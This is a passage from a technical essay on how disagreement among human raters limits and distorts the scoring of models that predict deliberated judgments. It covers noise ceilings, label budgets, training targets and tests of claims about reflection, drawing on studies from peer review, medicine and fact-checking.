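For verdicts with two options, a developer usually wants the highest possible accuracy instead of a correlation. Let m be the share of possible raters who would give the more common answer to an item. A perfect predictor gives that answer and matches a randomly chosen rater with probability m. Two random raters agree with probability

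a = m² + (1 − m)².

Because 1 − m is at most m, a is at most m² + m(1 − m), which equals m. So the predictor matches a rater at least as often as another rater would, and its accuracy over all items is at least the agreement rate A.

For the upper limit, solve the equation for m:

m = (1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2.

This curve gets flatter as a rises. Mixing clear and contested items therefore gives a lower average m than having every item contested to the same degree, if the average agreement is the same. The best possible accuracy lies in this range:

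A ≤ best accuracy ≤ (1 + √(2A − 1)) / 2.

At NeurIPS in 2014, the two committees agreed on 74.1 percent of papers, so a perfect predictor of one committee's decisions would have an accuracy between 74.1 and 84.7 percent. Both ends of the range fit the committees' acceptance rates. At the low end, 48 percent of papers are certain to be rejected, 52 percent have an even chance of acceptance, and almost none are certain to be accepted. At the high end, about 85 percent of committees would give the same verdict on each paper, and that majority verdict is acceptance for 16 percent of papers.

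A third committee would help tell these cases apart. Of the papers that both other committees accepted, it would accept 51 percent in the coin-toss case and 74 percent in the other.

A model that always answered "reject" would be right about 74 percent of the time, which is as often as two expert committees agreed with each other. A model could therefore reach that accuracy without learning anything about the papers. The table below makes the same comparison for the four sets of judgments discussed earlier.

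| Judges | Agreement rate | Accuracy of always giving the commoner verdict | Upper limit on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2014 committees | 74.1% | 73.8% | 84.7% |
| NeurIPS 2021 committees | 77.0% | 77.3% | 86.7% |
| Medical experts | 80.7% | 88.6% | 89.2% |
| Fact-checkers | 67.5% | 74.4% | 79.6% |

In three of the four rows, the constant answer's accuracy is higher than the agreement rate. A perfect predictor can't do worse than a constant answer, so in those rows the constant answer's accuracy is the better lower limit on the best possible score. For the medical experts, a perfect model could beat always answering "error" by at most 0.6 percentage points. These labels are therefore almost useless for comparing models by accuracy, despite 81 percent agreement between experts. The developer would need to add sections that nobody disputed, or get more verdicts on the disputed ones.

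The limits are also less certain when there are few items. With 166 papers, the 95 percent interval for the 2014 agreement rate is about 67 to 81 percent, and the corresponding range for the upper limit is 80 to 89 percent.

### More than two answers and very few raters

Suppose raters can answer "true", "half true" or "false". A perfect predictor gives the most common answer, so the lowest possible error rate on an item is one minus the share of raters who chose that answer. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (Inoshita, 2026) calculates this minimum for each item and then averages over items.

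Inoshita also reports a bound based on Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory. It uses the entropy H of the raters' answers, which measures in bits how unpredictable they are. With K possible answers, any predictor's error rate e must satisfy

H ≤ h(e) + e log₂(K − 1),

where h(e) is the entropy of an event with probability e. For two answers, this gives exactly the floor described above. For three or more, it can be much too optimistic. If raters split evenly between "false" and "half true" and nobody chooses "true", H is 1 bit and the inequality allows an error rate of 23 percent. But any predictor would be wrong at least half the time. Inoshita therefore uses the exact floor for accuracy and the Fano bound as a supplement.

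In practice, nobody knows the true shares, and estimating them from three raters makes labels look more consistent than they are. If 70 percent of possible raters would call a claim false, a perfect predictor will disagree with a randomly chosen rater 30 percent of the time. Three raters will all give the same answer 37 percent of the time, and the lowest possible error rate will then appear to be zero. Otherwise they split two to one, and it will appear to be 33 percent. The average estimate is 21 percent, so the developer would put the highest possible accuracy at 79 percent instead of 70.

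Statistical corrections exist, but their results differ widely. Inoshita applied several to GoEmotions, a collection of texts with about 3.4 emotion labels each. With the emotions grouped into seven classes, the estimated error floor ranged from 26 to 39 percent. Between 38 and 103 percent of one classifier's error was unavoidable, according to these estimates. The lowest figure implies that the classifier could have avoided most of its mistakes, while the highest is impossible because unavoidable error can't exceed total error. Under the most cautious assumptions, the only conclusion that held was that at least about 33 percent of the error was unavoidable.

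These were quick labels, but deliberated judgments will often have even fewer raters per item. A developer with three deliberated judgments per claim should give a range for the best score a model could reach, and doubt any statement that a model has reached it. Adding raters on a random subset of items would narrow the range more convincingly than a more sophisticated correction.

The ceiling also depends on whether the developer scores the model against individual verdicts or majority votes, so a ceiling computed for one doesn't apply to the other. On the claim that 70 percent of raters would call false, a perfect predictor matches one rater 70 percent of the time but the majority of five raters 84 percent of the time.

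### Using r in place of √r

People often treat r, the agreement between raters, as the highest score a model could reach, which makes models look better than they are. *SCRIBE* (Kolling, Moussa and colleagues, 2026) avoids this error and shows how much the choice of maximum matters. In the study, 921 people rated how strongly properties applied to words, either alone or in a sentence. For example, "knife" might suggest harm in a sentence about someone cutting himself but not in one about someone chopping vegetables. A single rating had a reliability of 0.24 to 0.40, depending on the type of context, and the average of eight ratings had a reliability of 0.72 to 0.84, as the Spearman–Brown formula predicts.

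The language models' combined scores correlated with the average human ratings at 0.64 to 0.73. Kolling and colleagues divided these correlations by the square root of the reliability and found that the models reached 75 to 81 percent of the ceiling. Dividing by the reliability itself would have given 87 to 93 percent.

A developer makes the opposite error, setting the ceiling too high, by computing it for the average of eight raters but scoring the model against only one. The ceiling and the score must use the same number of labels per item.

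### Using the same labels twice

If three raters answer every question by tossing a coin, each will match the majority 75 percent of the time, because their own vote helps decide the majority. No model could correctly predict a fresh answer from one of these raters more than half the time, so a developer who took 75 percent as the best possible score would set the ceiling too high.

Numerical ratings have the same problem. Cumlin describes how earlier studies of speech quality correlated the average of half the raters with the average of all of them. The full average includes that half's ratings, so even purely random ratings would produce a correlation of about 0.71. In one speech data set, this method gave a reliability of 0.72, while two separate groups of raters correlated at only 0.30.

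Inoshita avoids the problem by splitting each item's annotators into two groups, then using one group's labels to compute the ceiling and the other's to score the model. The model should not have been trained on either group's labels for those items, or it may have memorized the errors in them. No model can outdo a perfect predictor, so Inoshita treats a score clearly above the ceiling as a sign that something is wrong. Test labels may have leaked into training, the developer may have used different kinds of labels for the ceiling and the score, or the ceiling may be too low.

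### Leaving out sessions and formats

The ceiling also depends on how much of the variation the developer counts as error. In the invented example from earlier, one rater's scores for the same arguments in two sessions correlate at 0.79, so the ceiling is 0.89. That ceiling is right for a model of that rater but too high for a model of what people in general conclude, because such a model can't predict the rater's lasting reactions to particular arguments.

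The ceiling falls to 0.79 with two raters and to 0.73 with two raters and two formats. If raters repeat their judgments in a single afternoon, the estimated ceiling is too high, because they remember their earlier answers and are in a similar mood, which makes them look more consistent than they are.

A model can reach the best possible score in one format and still score poorly in another. The table below shows how two ideal models would score against one rater's labels in the same example.

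| What the model predicts perfectly | Correlation with labels from format A | Correlation with labels from format B |
|---|---|---|
| The average verdict under format A | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| The part of the verdict that is the same in all formats | 0.73 | 0.73 |

A developer who tested only with format A would choose the model that has learned that format's quirks. That might be the right choice for predicting PolitiFact's rulings, because the quirks are part of what the model should predict. The other model is better if the goal is to predict what people conclude regardless of how they deliberate, but the developer could only discover this by testing with labels from a second format.

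### Models that are better than the raters

The ceiling limits how well a model can match noisy labels, but it doesn't limit how well the model can match S, the stable value behind them. A single label has a correlation of √r with S. If a model has a correlation of c with a single fresh label, its correlation with S is c / √r, because the label's error lowers the observed correlation by a factor of √r. The model therefore correlates more strongly with S than a single rater does whenever c is greater than r.

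In the jury example, a model with a seemingly poor correlation of 0.40 with one set of juries' dollar awards would have a correlation of 0.40 / 0.49, or 0.82, with the average award of all possible juries. A single set of juries would have a correlation of 0.49 with that average. Any model that correlates above 0.24 with one set's awards would therefore correlate better with the average than a single set of juries does. Inoshita likewise cites simulations by Richie and colleagues showing that agreement between annotators isn't an upper limit on a model's performance.

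This is why a developer can train on unreliable labels and still get a useful model, and why a model's score can change when it is measured against better labels. Moll and colleagues' AI system matched 75 percent of the adjudicated answers about myeloma patients. On 50 of the other questions, the hematologist later found the adjudicated answer wrong or both answers defensible, and counting these in the system's favor would raise its score to 86 percent. The higher score is somewhat generous, because the hematologist reviewed only the disagreements and would have missed any questions on which the system and the adjudicated answer were both wrong.

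Predicting S more accurately is useful only if S is what the developer wants, because a model that predicts S perfectly also reproduces every mistake the raters share.

A high share of the ceiling also doesn't show what the model relies on. For *Non-Identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026) trained image-recognition networks to predict how authentic AI-generated pictures look to people. Several reached about 80 percent of the ceiling. The scores alone didn't reveal that one family of networks did so mainly by tracking image quality, which people rated separately and which tends to correlate with authenticity.

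Re Depaolini and Hasson also adjusted the ceiling for randomness in training. They trained each network ten times, measured how well the ten versions' predictions correlated, and set the ceiling at the square root of the product of human reliability and model reliability. With a human reliability of 0.80 and a model reliability of 0.90, the ceiling would be 0.85 instead of 0.89. This adjustment makes sense for studying a type of network, but a developer who plans to release one trained model should use the ceiling based on human reliability alone, because the model's inconsistency will affect users as well as its other errors.

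A correlation also doesn't measure whether predictions are too high or too low overall. In the study by Kolling and colleagues, people's ratings of properties of words without context averaged 3.23 on a scale from 0 to 6, while the language models' ratings averaged 2.18. The models still reached 80 percent of the correlation ceiling. If the level matters, as it would for a model that decides how severely to punish, the developer should also measure squared error. The lowest possible average squared error is the variance of the error in the labels, or (1 − r) × Var(Y).

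Sometimes the ceiling shows that the labels are not the main problem. *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026) describes a system that predicts how safe a street feels from photographs, for planning walking routes. Parkinson, Liu and colleagues built the system, then collected 3,669 ratings of 494 images from people in the areas where it would operate. Its predictions correlated at only 0.26 with these ratings, although 0.74 was possible given how much the raters disagreed. A version that was 44 percent better on the original benchmark did no better with the local ratings (0.25).

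The deployed classifier was trained on only 49 labeled images, which may be part of the reason. More ratings of the 494 test images would not have fixed the problem, but the developers had to collect new ratings and measure their reliability to know this.

### Dividing by people's own consistency

When a model predicts one person's answers, the best score it could reach depends on how often that person would answer differently on another occasion. Some researchers therefore divide a model's score by how well people reproduce their own answers. *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) does this for 1,052 Americans. Each participant talked to an AI interviewer for two hours about their life and opinions, then completed several surveys and experiments. A language model read the interview transcript and tried to answer as that person would.

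The simulated people matched the real ones' answers 68.85 percent of the time on 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes and behavior. When the participants retook the survey two weeks later, they repeated 81.25 percent of their own answers. Dividing the first figure by the second gives a "normalized accuracy" of 0.85. *LLM Agents Grounded in Self-Reports Enable General-Purpose Simulation of Individuals*, a revised version of the study from April 2026, gives a figure of 83 percent for simulations based on interviews.

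Dividing by consistency is reasonable, because a model shouldn't lose credit when a participant picks "agree" one week and "strongly agree" the next. But someone who hears "85 percent" may think the model gets 85 percent of answers right, when it gets 69 percent.

The ratio is also well above zero even for random guessing, which would be right 27 percent of the time and get 0.33. A model that knew only a person's age, gender, race and political ideology got 0.71, so the 0.85 reached with the interview is about halfway from there to 1. When Park and colleagues randomly removed 80 percent of each transcript, the ratio was still 0.79. These comparisons are a better measure of what the model learned from the interview than the 0.85 alone.

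A ratio of 1 means that the model matches a person's answers as often as the person does on a second try. A model could score higher than that, because both of the person's attempts contain errors. For yes-or-no questions with a repeat rate of 81.25 percent, the formula above puts the best possible accuracy between 81 and 90 percent. With four options, the upper limit is also about 90 percent. A perfect model could therefore have a ratio of up to 1.1, so the simulations reached between 77 and 85 percent of the highest possible accuracy.

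For numerical answers, Park and colleagues divided the model's correlation by the correlation between the person's two sets of answers. According to the derivation above, they should have divided by the square root of that second correlation. The difference is small for their personality scores, where people's two sets correlated at 0.95, but it would be larger for less stable judgments. If people's two sets correlated at 0.50, a model with a correlation of 0.50 would have a ratio of 1 by their method but would reach only 71 percent of the ceiling.

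The ratio can rise simply because the questions are less clear. Suppose a model gets 60 percent of answers right on both a clear set of questions and a confusing one. If people repeat 90 percent of their answers on the clear set, the ratio there is 0.67. If they repeat 65 percent on the confusing set, the ratio there is 0.92. Anyone comparing models by this ratio should use the same people and questions for all of them, and publish both the accuracy and the repeat rate with it.

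Slow judgments would add another difficulty, because few people will deliberate twice on many items. Someone who would repeat 80 percent of their verdicts in the long run could easily repeat between 62 and 98 percent when tested on only 20 items. If a model matched 69 percent of that person's verdicts, dividing its match rate by the person's measured repeat rate could then give anything from 0.7 to 1.1. Pooling many people's repeats before dividing is safer.

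The timing of the sessions also affects the ratio. Park and colleagues compared the simulated people's answers with those participants gave after the interview, then compared participants' answers two weeks later with the same set. If someone changed their mind in between, their consistency fell but the model's accuracy did not, so the ratio went up. Park and colleagues could check how much this helped the model by scoring it against the answers from the second session.

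## Training on labels that disagree

A developer who knows how noisy the labels are must still decide how to use the remaining expert hours and what the model should predict. One judgment per item is usually enough for training, but testing requires more than one.

### Many items or many labels

Suppose a developer has 1,000 hours and each slow judgment takes one hour. Repeat sessions and a second format take 100 hours, and the test set takes 200. The other 700 hours could go to one judgment on each of 700 training items, or five judgments on each of 140.

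For a simple model, the trade-off is easy to calculate. Let the model fit p adjustable weights by least squares to n items with K labels each. Let σ² be the variance of the error in one label, and τ² the variance of the real differences between items that the model can't represent. If n is much larger than p, the limited data add a squared error of roughly

p × (τ² + σ²/K) / n.

With B judgments in total, n is B/K, so this equals p × (Kτ² + σ²) / B. The part due to label error, pσ²/B, depends only on the total number of judgments, so label error averages out as well across claims as within them. The other part, pKτ²/B, grows with K because another judgment of the same claim gives the model no information about other claims.

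The table uses invented values: σ² is 50, τ² is 10 and the model has 20 weights.

| Labels per training item | Items | Added squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 700 | 1.7 |
| 2 | 350 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 140 | 2.9 |

The advantage of single labels shrinks if items take longer to prepare. If finding each claim and saving the documents takes another half hour, the 700 hours cover 467 items with one label or 280 with two. The added errors are then almost equal, at 2.6 and 2.5. If each judgment takes five hours, the extra half hour matters little and single labels are better again.

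Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar (2017), in *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data*, reached a similar conclusion for classification. They proved that labeling many examples once is better than labeling fewer several times if the workers are accurate enough, and experiments with image labels supported this. Their method also estimates each worker's accuracy from single labels by checking how often the worker disagrees with the model. This is risky for contested questions, because if Alice adjusts budgets for inflation and most other workers don't, the method would treat her as a poor worker.

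Some overlap between raters is still useful early in labeling a training set. *Measuring complex constructs in large-scale text with computational social mixed methods* advises against collecting only one label per item for the whole set when the concept is subjective, because raters need to work out how to treat ambiguous cases. A developer could have several people judge the first few dozen items, fix the instructions, and then switch to one label per item.

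Another option is to decide, as labels come in, whether to relabel an old item or label a new one. *ActiveLab* (Goh and Mueller, 2023) describes a method that estimates which would be more informative, and the method needed far fewer labels than many alternatives. Because the relabeled items are not a random sample, they shouldn't also be used to measure reliability.

### Why the test set needs several labels

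During training, errors in different labels can cancel out, but in a test they count against the model.

In the example, the 200 test hours could cover one judgment each of 200 items or three judgments each of 66. A model that correlates at 0.88 with the stable values would correlate at about 0.62 with the single labels and 0.76 with the averages of three. The standard error is about 7 percent of the correlation in both cases, so the two designs measure the score equally precisely. But the developer needs repeated judgments of the same items to estimate the noise ceiling. With three judgments of each of the 66 items, the developer would estimate a single judgment's reliability at 0.50, with a 95 percent interval of roughly 0.36 to 0.64.

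Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017), in *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*, used more than 1.6 million images that no panel had adjudicated to train a system that detects diabetic eye disease. For the 3,737 images used to choose settings and the 1,958 used for testing, three retina specialists graded each image separately and then discussed any disagreement until they reached consensus.

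The better test labels made an improvement in the system easier to detect. With sharper input images, the system's score for detecting mild or worse disease rose from 0.952 to 0.984 when tested against the consensus, but only slightly when tested against the majority of the specialists' initial grades. A team with only the initial grades might have abandoned the sharper images. Consensus was a sensible standard here because specialists could point to a tiny lesion that a colleague had missed.

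### How many raters a comparison needs

The best split of a test budget also depends on how the developer scores the model. In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) simulated raters and two models, one that answered just as the raters did and a worse one that drew 30 percent of its answers from noise. They then looked for the fewest ratings needed to tell the two models apart reliably. The table shows the best splits for three of their data sets, with item counts rounded.

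| Ratings simulated | Scoring the majority answer | Scoring the full spread of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity of comments | 2,500 items, 1 rater each | 8 items, 120 raters each |
| Safety of chatbot conversations | 1,000 items, 1 rater each | 6 items, 80 raters each |
| Offensiveness across cultures | 1,250 items, 2 raters each | 7 items, 140 raters each |

*Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026), which summarizes this work for Google Research, recommends using more items to score the majority answer and more raters per item to score the spread of answers. Scoring the spread often takes more than ten raters per item. About 1,000 ratings can be enough if they are divided well between items and raters.

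The general advice is sound, but the exact splits are not a reliable guide. Six conversations are too few to show how a model handles different topics, however many people rate them. The simulated models also gave as many answers per item as there were raters, and each model was scored on its majority answer. Adding raters therefore added model answers, which canceled out more of the worse model's mistakes and narrowed the gap between the models. This partly explains why extra raters seemed useless for scoring the majority answer. A model that gives one fixed answer per item would not improve in this way.

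Detecting small differences between models requires far more data. Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024) found in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (presented at the language-processing conference EACL in 2026) that even five to ten responses per item are too few for many common measures. When they compared models by their average distance from the mean human rating, a test with 1,000 items needed at least 25 raters per item. At an hour per judgment, that would take one person more than 12 years of full-time work. When they instead counted the items on which each model came closer, adding items helped more than adding raters.

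These simulations treat every response as if it came from a new rater. In practice, the same people judge many items, and adding items doesn't average out their habits. When *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) accounted for these habits, the best number of raters per item for the chatbot conversations rose from 40 to 100. A developer with 200 test hours should therefore expect to detect only large differences between models, and should spread the judgments over as many qualified people as possible.

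### Errors that cancel and errors the model learns

A model can be more accurate than the people who labeled its training data. Suppose the training set has 100 similar claims by governors that they cut spending, all false. A different rater judges each claim, and the model has to give the same answer to all 100 because it can't tell them apart.

Suppose 100 raters judge a false claim that spending fell over several budget years. If each rater has a 30 percent chance of making a careless mistake, about 70 labels will be "false" and the model will learn to answer "false". If instead 60 percent of raters check only the first year, when spending did fall, about 60 labels will be "true" and the model will learn to answer "true".

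| | Independent mistakes | Shared shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Labels that are correct | 70% | 40% |
| Answer the model learns | "false" | "true" |
| Model's accuracy against the full budgets | 100% | 0% |
| Model's score on new labels from the same kind of raters | 70% | 60% |

More labels would only make the second model more confident. It would also score better on the test, because a model that gave the right answer would match only 40 percent of the new labels.

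In *Transcendence* (2024), a chess model trained only on games by players up to a certain rating could outperform them. Players make different mistakes, so choosing the model's most probable move works like a majority vote. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025) adds the condition that the experts' errors be uncorrelated.

Shared errors had the opposite effect in a study of skin cancer. In *Effects of Label Noise on Deep Learning-Based Skin Cancer Classification*, Hekler, Kather and colleagues (2020) used 804 images of melanomas and harmless moles, each with a biopsy result and a majority verdict from an average of 21 dermatologists. They trained one set of networks on the verdicts and another on the biopsy results.

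| Trained on | Accuracy against dermatologists | Accuracy against biopsy |
|---|---|---|
| Dermatologists' majority verdict | 75.0% | 64.2% |
| Biopsy | 64.5% | 73.8% |

The dermatologists' majority was right on 65 percent of the test images. If their mistakes had been random, even a network that always gave the biopsy result would have matched their verdicts only 65 percent of the time. The networks trained on the verdicts matched 75 percent of them, so they must have learned patterns in the mistakes. Having about 21 people judge each image did not remove those patterns. These were probably quick judgments of unusually difficult cases, but people who take their time can share mistakes too.

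Even random errors do some harm when there are few items, because a large network can memorize the wrong labels. Hibi, Zhu and Tyrrell (2023), in *Can Machine Learning Be Better than Biased Readers?*, added errors to the labels of 1,000 chest X-rays, and an ordinary network became less accurate as the errors increased. Penalizing the network for giving different answers to two altered copies of the same image reduced the damage. Hibi and colleagues warn that a bias shared by all readers is nearly impossible to correct and results in an "accurate but biased" model.

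Who judges which claims can affect whether an error cancels out. If one lenient rater judges all the health claims, the model will learn that health claims tend to be true. Assigning claims to raters at random prevents this at no extra cost. Randomly splitting the training items between two formats likewise weakens the effect of each format's peculiarities, though the model will still learn any error that both formats produce.

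### What the model should predict

The choice of target depends on what the disagreement means.

| Target | What it assumes | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Majority label | There is one right answer, and most raters find it | A 51–49 split looks the same as a 99–1 split |
| Mean rating | Distances on the scale are meaningful, and differences between raters are error | Half 1s and half 5s look the same as all 3s |
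| Full distribution of answers | The raters represent the people whose views matter | Who gave which answer, and whether they would repeat it |
| One person's answer | That person's lasting view is worth predicting | What other people would conclude |

Predicting the full distribution may seem to require many labels per item, but it doesn't. Let p be the shares of people who would give each answer, and q the model's probabilities. The usual training penalty for a single label y is −log q(y). If y is a random draw from p, the average penalty is

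−Σ p(y) log q(y),

which is smallest when q equals p. If 60 of 100 similar claims have the label "false" and 40 have the label "true", the model learns probabilities of 60 and 40 percent even though each claim has only one label.

*Same Target, Different Basins* (Gheibi and Ghazizadeh, 2026) compared three ways of training a network, using 10,000 images that had each been categorized by many people. One network trained on the full distribution of answers for each image, another on a single answer drawn anew in each pass through the data, and a third on the majority label. All three chose the most common category about equally often (86 to 87 percent). Their average penalty on the full distributions was 0.51 for the first two networks but 0.73 for the third, which was too confident on images that people found ambiguous.

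A developer who has only one label per item can't draw a new label in each training pass. When Gheibi and Ghazizadeh kept each drawn label for 50 passes, the penalty rose from 0.50 to 0.67. Such a developer should therefore use fewer passes or a smaller model to limit memorization.

*Distributions In, Distributions Out* (Singh, Tiwari and colleagues, 2025) compares training on the full distribution of annotators' labels with training on the majority label, using three data sets. Training on distributions raised accuracy from 51.8 to 55.3 percent at judging whether one sentence follows from another, and made no significant difference to accuracy on the other two data sets. It also brought predictions closer to the human distributions on all three. The paper reports an average improvement of 32 percent, but in its results divergence from the human distributions fell by 32, 13 and 16 percent,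 an average of 20 percent.

The benefits may be smaller on other tasks. For labels of sexism in Arabic comments, *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) reports that training on distributions or individual answers changed which comments the model got right more than it changed how closely the model matched the annotators overall. The models trained on distributions were also only slightly better than a simple word-based model at identifying the comments people disagreed on. A developer who needs a model to predict where people will disagree should test that ability separately.

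Predicting individuals can also be a good way to predict a group. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in which fifteen teams tried to predict the distribution of answers, each annotator's answer, or both. The three systems that best predicted the distribution all predicted individuals and then combined the predictions. *Different fundus imaging modalities and technical factors in AI screening*, a review of eye-disease screening, cites a similar result in which modeling each grader separately and averaging the predictions worked better than modeling the average grader.

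Predicting each person's answers was harder on the competition's irony data, which had 506 annotators. The best system was wrong 28.9 percent of the time, compared with 31.6 percent for always giving the most common answer. Every annotator in the test data was also in the training data, so the results don't show how well this approach works for new people.

Modeling each annotator separately requires many labels per person, which take a long time to collect when judgments are slow. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026), which compares targets for labeling hate speech, gives annotators their own model output only if they have at least 50 training posts. At an hour per judgment, 700 hours would provide 50 labels each from just 14 people.

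None of these experiments used deliberated judgments, so developers will have to compare training targets on their own task. Until they do, the full distribution of labels is the safest default for ratings and verdicts, because the majority answer and the mean can both be calculated from it.

### Dropping disputed items

Some developers remove items that raters disagree on. As Kraus and Kroll point out, this assumes that each item has a single true label that disagreement has obscured. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a benchmark about responsibility and blame that excludes every question two experts labeled differently. This removed 1,161 of 8,800 questions and changed how common each label was.

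Removing items that raters disagree on also makes the remaining items look more certain than they are. Suppose half of the claims are clear, with 95 percent of people giving the same answer, and half are contested, with a 60–40 split. Two raters judge each claim, and the developer keeps only those they agree on. Contested claims fall from 50 to 36 percent of the data. Of the contested claims that remain, 69 percent carry the more common answer, so a model would learn to be more confident than the 60–40 split justifies.

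Filtering the test set also raises scores. A perfect predictor would match 77.5 percent of single labels in the full set but 88.6 percent of those left after filtering. A developer could mistake this gain for progress, even though the model would do no better on new claims. The filter would also discard work that took 29 percent of the expert hours.

Removing items makes more sense when the labels are simply wrong. *Data filtering methods for training language models* (2026) tested a method that flags probable label errors. On a noisy collection of texts, the method removed 35 percent of the training examples and raised the F1 score, a measure of classification accuracy, from 0.644 to 0.658. On a cleaner collection, it removed 3.75 percent and the score fell from 0.935 to 0.932. Many of the examples flagged in the cleaner collection were labeled sarcastic or neutral, where the right label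 is often a matter of opinion.

A developer should therefore remove a label only when there is evidence that the rater made a mistake, such as reading the wrong year's budget. If the rater can correct the label, it can stay in the data. In any case, the developer should keep disputed items in the test set, because the model will be used on both clear and disputed items. The developer should also report results for the two kinds separately.

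## Testing a claim that a model has learned what reflection would conclude

A model can score close to the noise ceiling on deliberated labels and still not have learned what people would conclude on reflection. The score shows that it predicted the verdicts specific people reached on specific items after a limited amount of thought. A claim about what people would conclude on reflection usually also covers other people, other formats and longer thought, and the test labels may include none of these.

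### From new items to ideal reflection

The table lists the possible claims from weakest to strongest.

| The model predicts | Evidence needed | Can labels settle it? |
|---|---|---|
| New verdicts from the same raters in the same format | Labels on items left out of training | Yes |
| Verdicts from new raters and later sessions | Labels from people who supplied no training labels, and from sessions held later | Yes, for similar people and gaps |
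| Verdicts in other reasonable formats | Labels from formats left out of training | Only for the formats tested |
| Verdicts after longer reflection than any in the data | A trend over shorter times, then a few longer deliberations | Only up to the longest time tested |
| What ideal reflection would conclude | Indirect evidence, since there is no verdict to compare with | No |

Evidence for one claim doesn't carry over to the next. A developer who has tested a model only on new items can say only that it predicts these raters when they judge in this way.

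### New items, raters and sessions

Testing even the weakest claim requires items that are new to the model. In the 2018 study, Evans and colleagues drew the test judgments at random from the whole data set, so the same people and questions could appear in both training and testing. For about a fifth of the test judgments, the training data could include the same person's fast answer to the same question. This was a fair test of their task, which was to fill in missing slow answers, but it couldn't show how well a model would do on a question that nobody had judged yet.

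New items may also be too similar to old ones. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) changed a few words in each of 30 short moral scenarios, so that the text stayed similar but the meaning changed. In one, a campaign to release wrongfully convicted prisoners became one to release rightfully convicted prisoners. People's average rating of the campaigner fell from 2.6 to −1.35 on a scale from −4 to 4, while GPT‑4o-mini's went from 3.86 to 3.81. Across the scenarios, four models' ratings correlated with people's at 0.97 to 0.99 on the original wording but at 0.46 to 0.64 on the new. Nearly 190 people rated each version, so noise in the averages can't explain the drop in correlation.

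Those were quick ratings, newer models may do better, and some of the new scenarios are odd, such as one involving an elderly mosquito. But the method would work for slow judgments too. A developer could edit the saved budget documents so that Massachusetts spending ends at $20 billion instead of $27.92 billion, then have the raters and the model judge Romney's claim again. A model that had learned only that fact-checkers usually reject such boasts would still answer "false".

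In a test on new raters, the number of raters can matter more than the number of judgments. Suppose a model's rate of agreement with each person has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points across people. If five new raters supply the test labels, the choice of raters alone gives the average score a standard error of 4.5 points, however many items they judge. With 50 raters, that error falls to 1.4 points.

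Testing a model on later sessions can reveal errors that a test within one session misses. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, ran a larger version of the kidney experiment and analyzed 404 people who completed at least three sessions. They trained a model on each person's choices from one session and tested it on their choices in later sessions. In three of four comparisons, the error rate for the least consistent participants rose with the number of choices since training.

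Inconsistent answers lower the best possible score, but if these participants had been equally inconsistent in every session, the error rate would have stayed level. The rise suggests that they changed how they decided or became more careless. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone can't show why people changed. Even the more consistent participants came to rely on fewer features of the patients, which could reflect fatigue or a settled view. A developer therefore has to decide in advance whether the model should predict the earlier or the later verdict, and should ask raters for their reasons. The participants made quick choices over a period of days, so verdicts reached more slowly might change more or less.

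### Formats left out of training

A developer can test a claim about other formats by collecting labels in several formats, training on some and testing on the rest. If a model trained on private verdicts matches only 75 percent of group verdicts, it may have learned habits peculiar to private judgment, or group verdicts may just be harder to predict. Training a second model on the same number of group verdicts would help to separate these explanations. If the second model matches 85 percent of new group verdicts, the change of format probably lowered the first model's score by about ten points. If it also matches 75 percent, the change probably had little effect.

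Testing a model on one new format samples only one format, no matter how many verdicts the test collects. Suppose a model fails in a fifth of the formats that its developer would accept as reasonable. A test on one randomly chosen format would miss the problem 80 percent of the time, and a test on three would miss it 51 percent of the time. It would take 14 formats to bring the chance of missing it below 5 percent. Few developers can test that many, so they should choose the formats in which the model is most likely to fail. For Romney's claim, they could change which budget table raters see first.

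### Longer reflection and ideal reflection

A data set has no labels for checking a model's predictions about longer reflection than any it contains. But a developer can run a similar test on shorter reflection by training a model on verdicts that took up to ten minutes, with the time as an input, and testing it on one-hour verdicts. The developer can then train on verdicts of up to an hour and test on five-hour ones. A model that passes both tests has shown some ability to extend a trend, but a trend can reverse with more reflection. For example, the probability that the imaginary Alice gave Romney's claim rose between 320 and 540 seconds, but fell to zero after days of research.

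Deliberative polls are another source of judgments made after longer thought. *DeliberationBench* (2026) says they aim to find out what a representative sample of the public would think if it had the time and resources to consider an issue more deeply. Organizers survey participants before and after they deliberate. A model that predicted the results of the second survey would have passed a demanding test, but only of whether it can predict what people think after that much deliberation.

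A model that correctly predicts what people would conclude after long reflection may score badly against labels from shorter reflection. Evans and colleagues scored a hypothetical "clairvoyant" model that always gave PolitiFact's ruling with full confidence. Its mean squared error in predicting participants' slow answers, for which they had up to six more minutes, was 0.242, far worse than the 0.137 for guessing 50 percent every time. Many participants were still unsure when their time ran out. A version that instead used the ruling to give the average answer for true or false statements had an error of 0.112, lower than any of the real algorithms. So a model's score against six-minute labels is weak evidence, in either direction, of whether it predicts what people would conclude after days.

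No label can record the result of ideal reflection, because nobody has carried it out, and reflection may have many endpoints. Indirect evidence can still make the claim that a model has learned that result more or less plausible. The developer should doubt the claim if people study the model's verdict and reasons for days and still reject it, but has some reason to trust it if careful groups keep reaching the same verdict in many formats.

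Agreement among models is weaker evidence because they may share mistakes. In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026), review scores from GPT‑5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 for 60 conference papers correlated at 0.49 with each other but only 0.15 with human reviewers' scores. The human reviewers' scores correlated at only 0.14 with one another, so noise accounts for much of the low agreement between humans and models. But the models evidently shared something that the humans did not. The humans scored the papers before reading the authors' replies, so their final scores might have agreed more or less with the models' scores.

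### Items where reflection changed the answer

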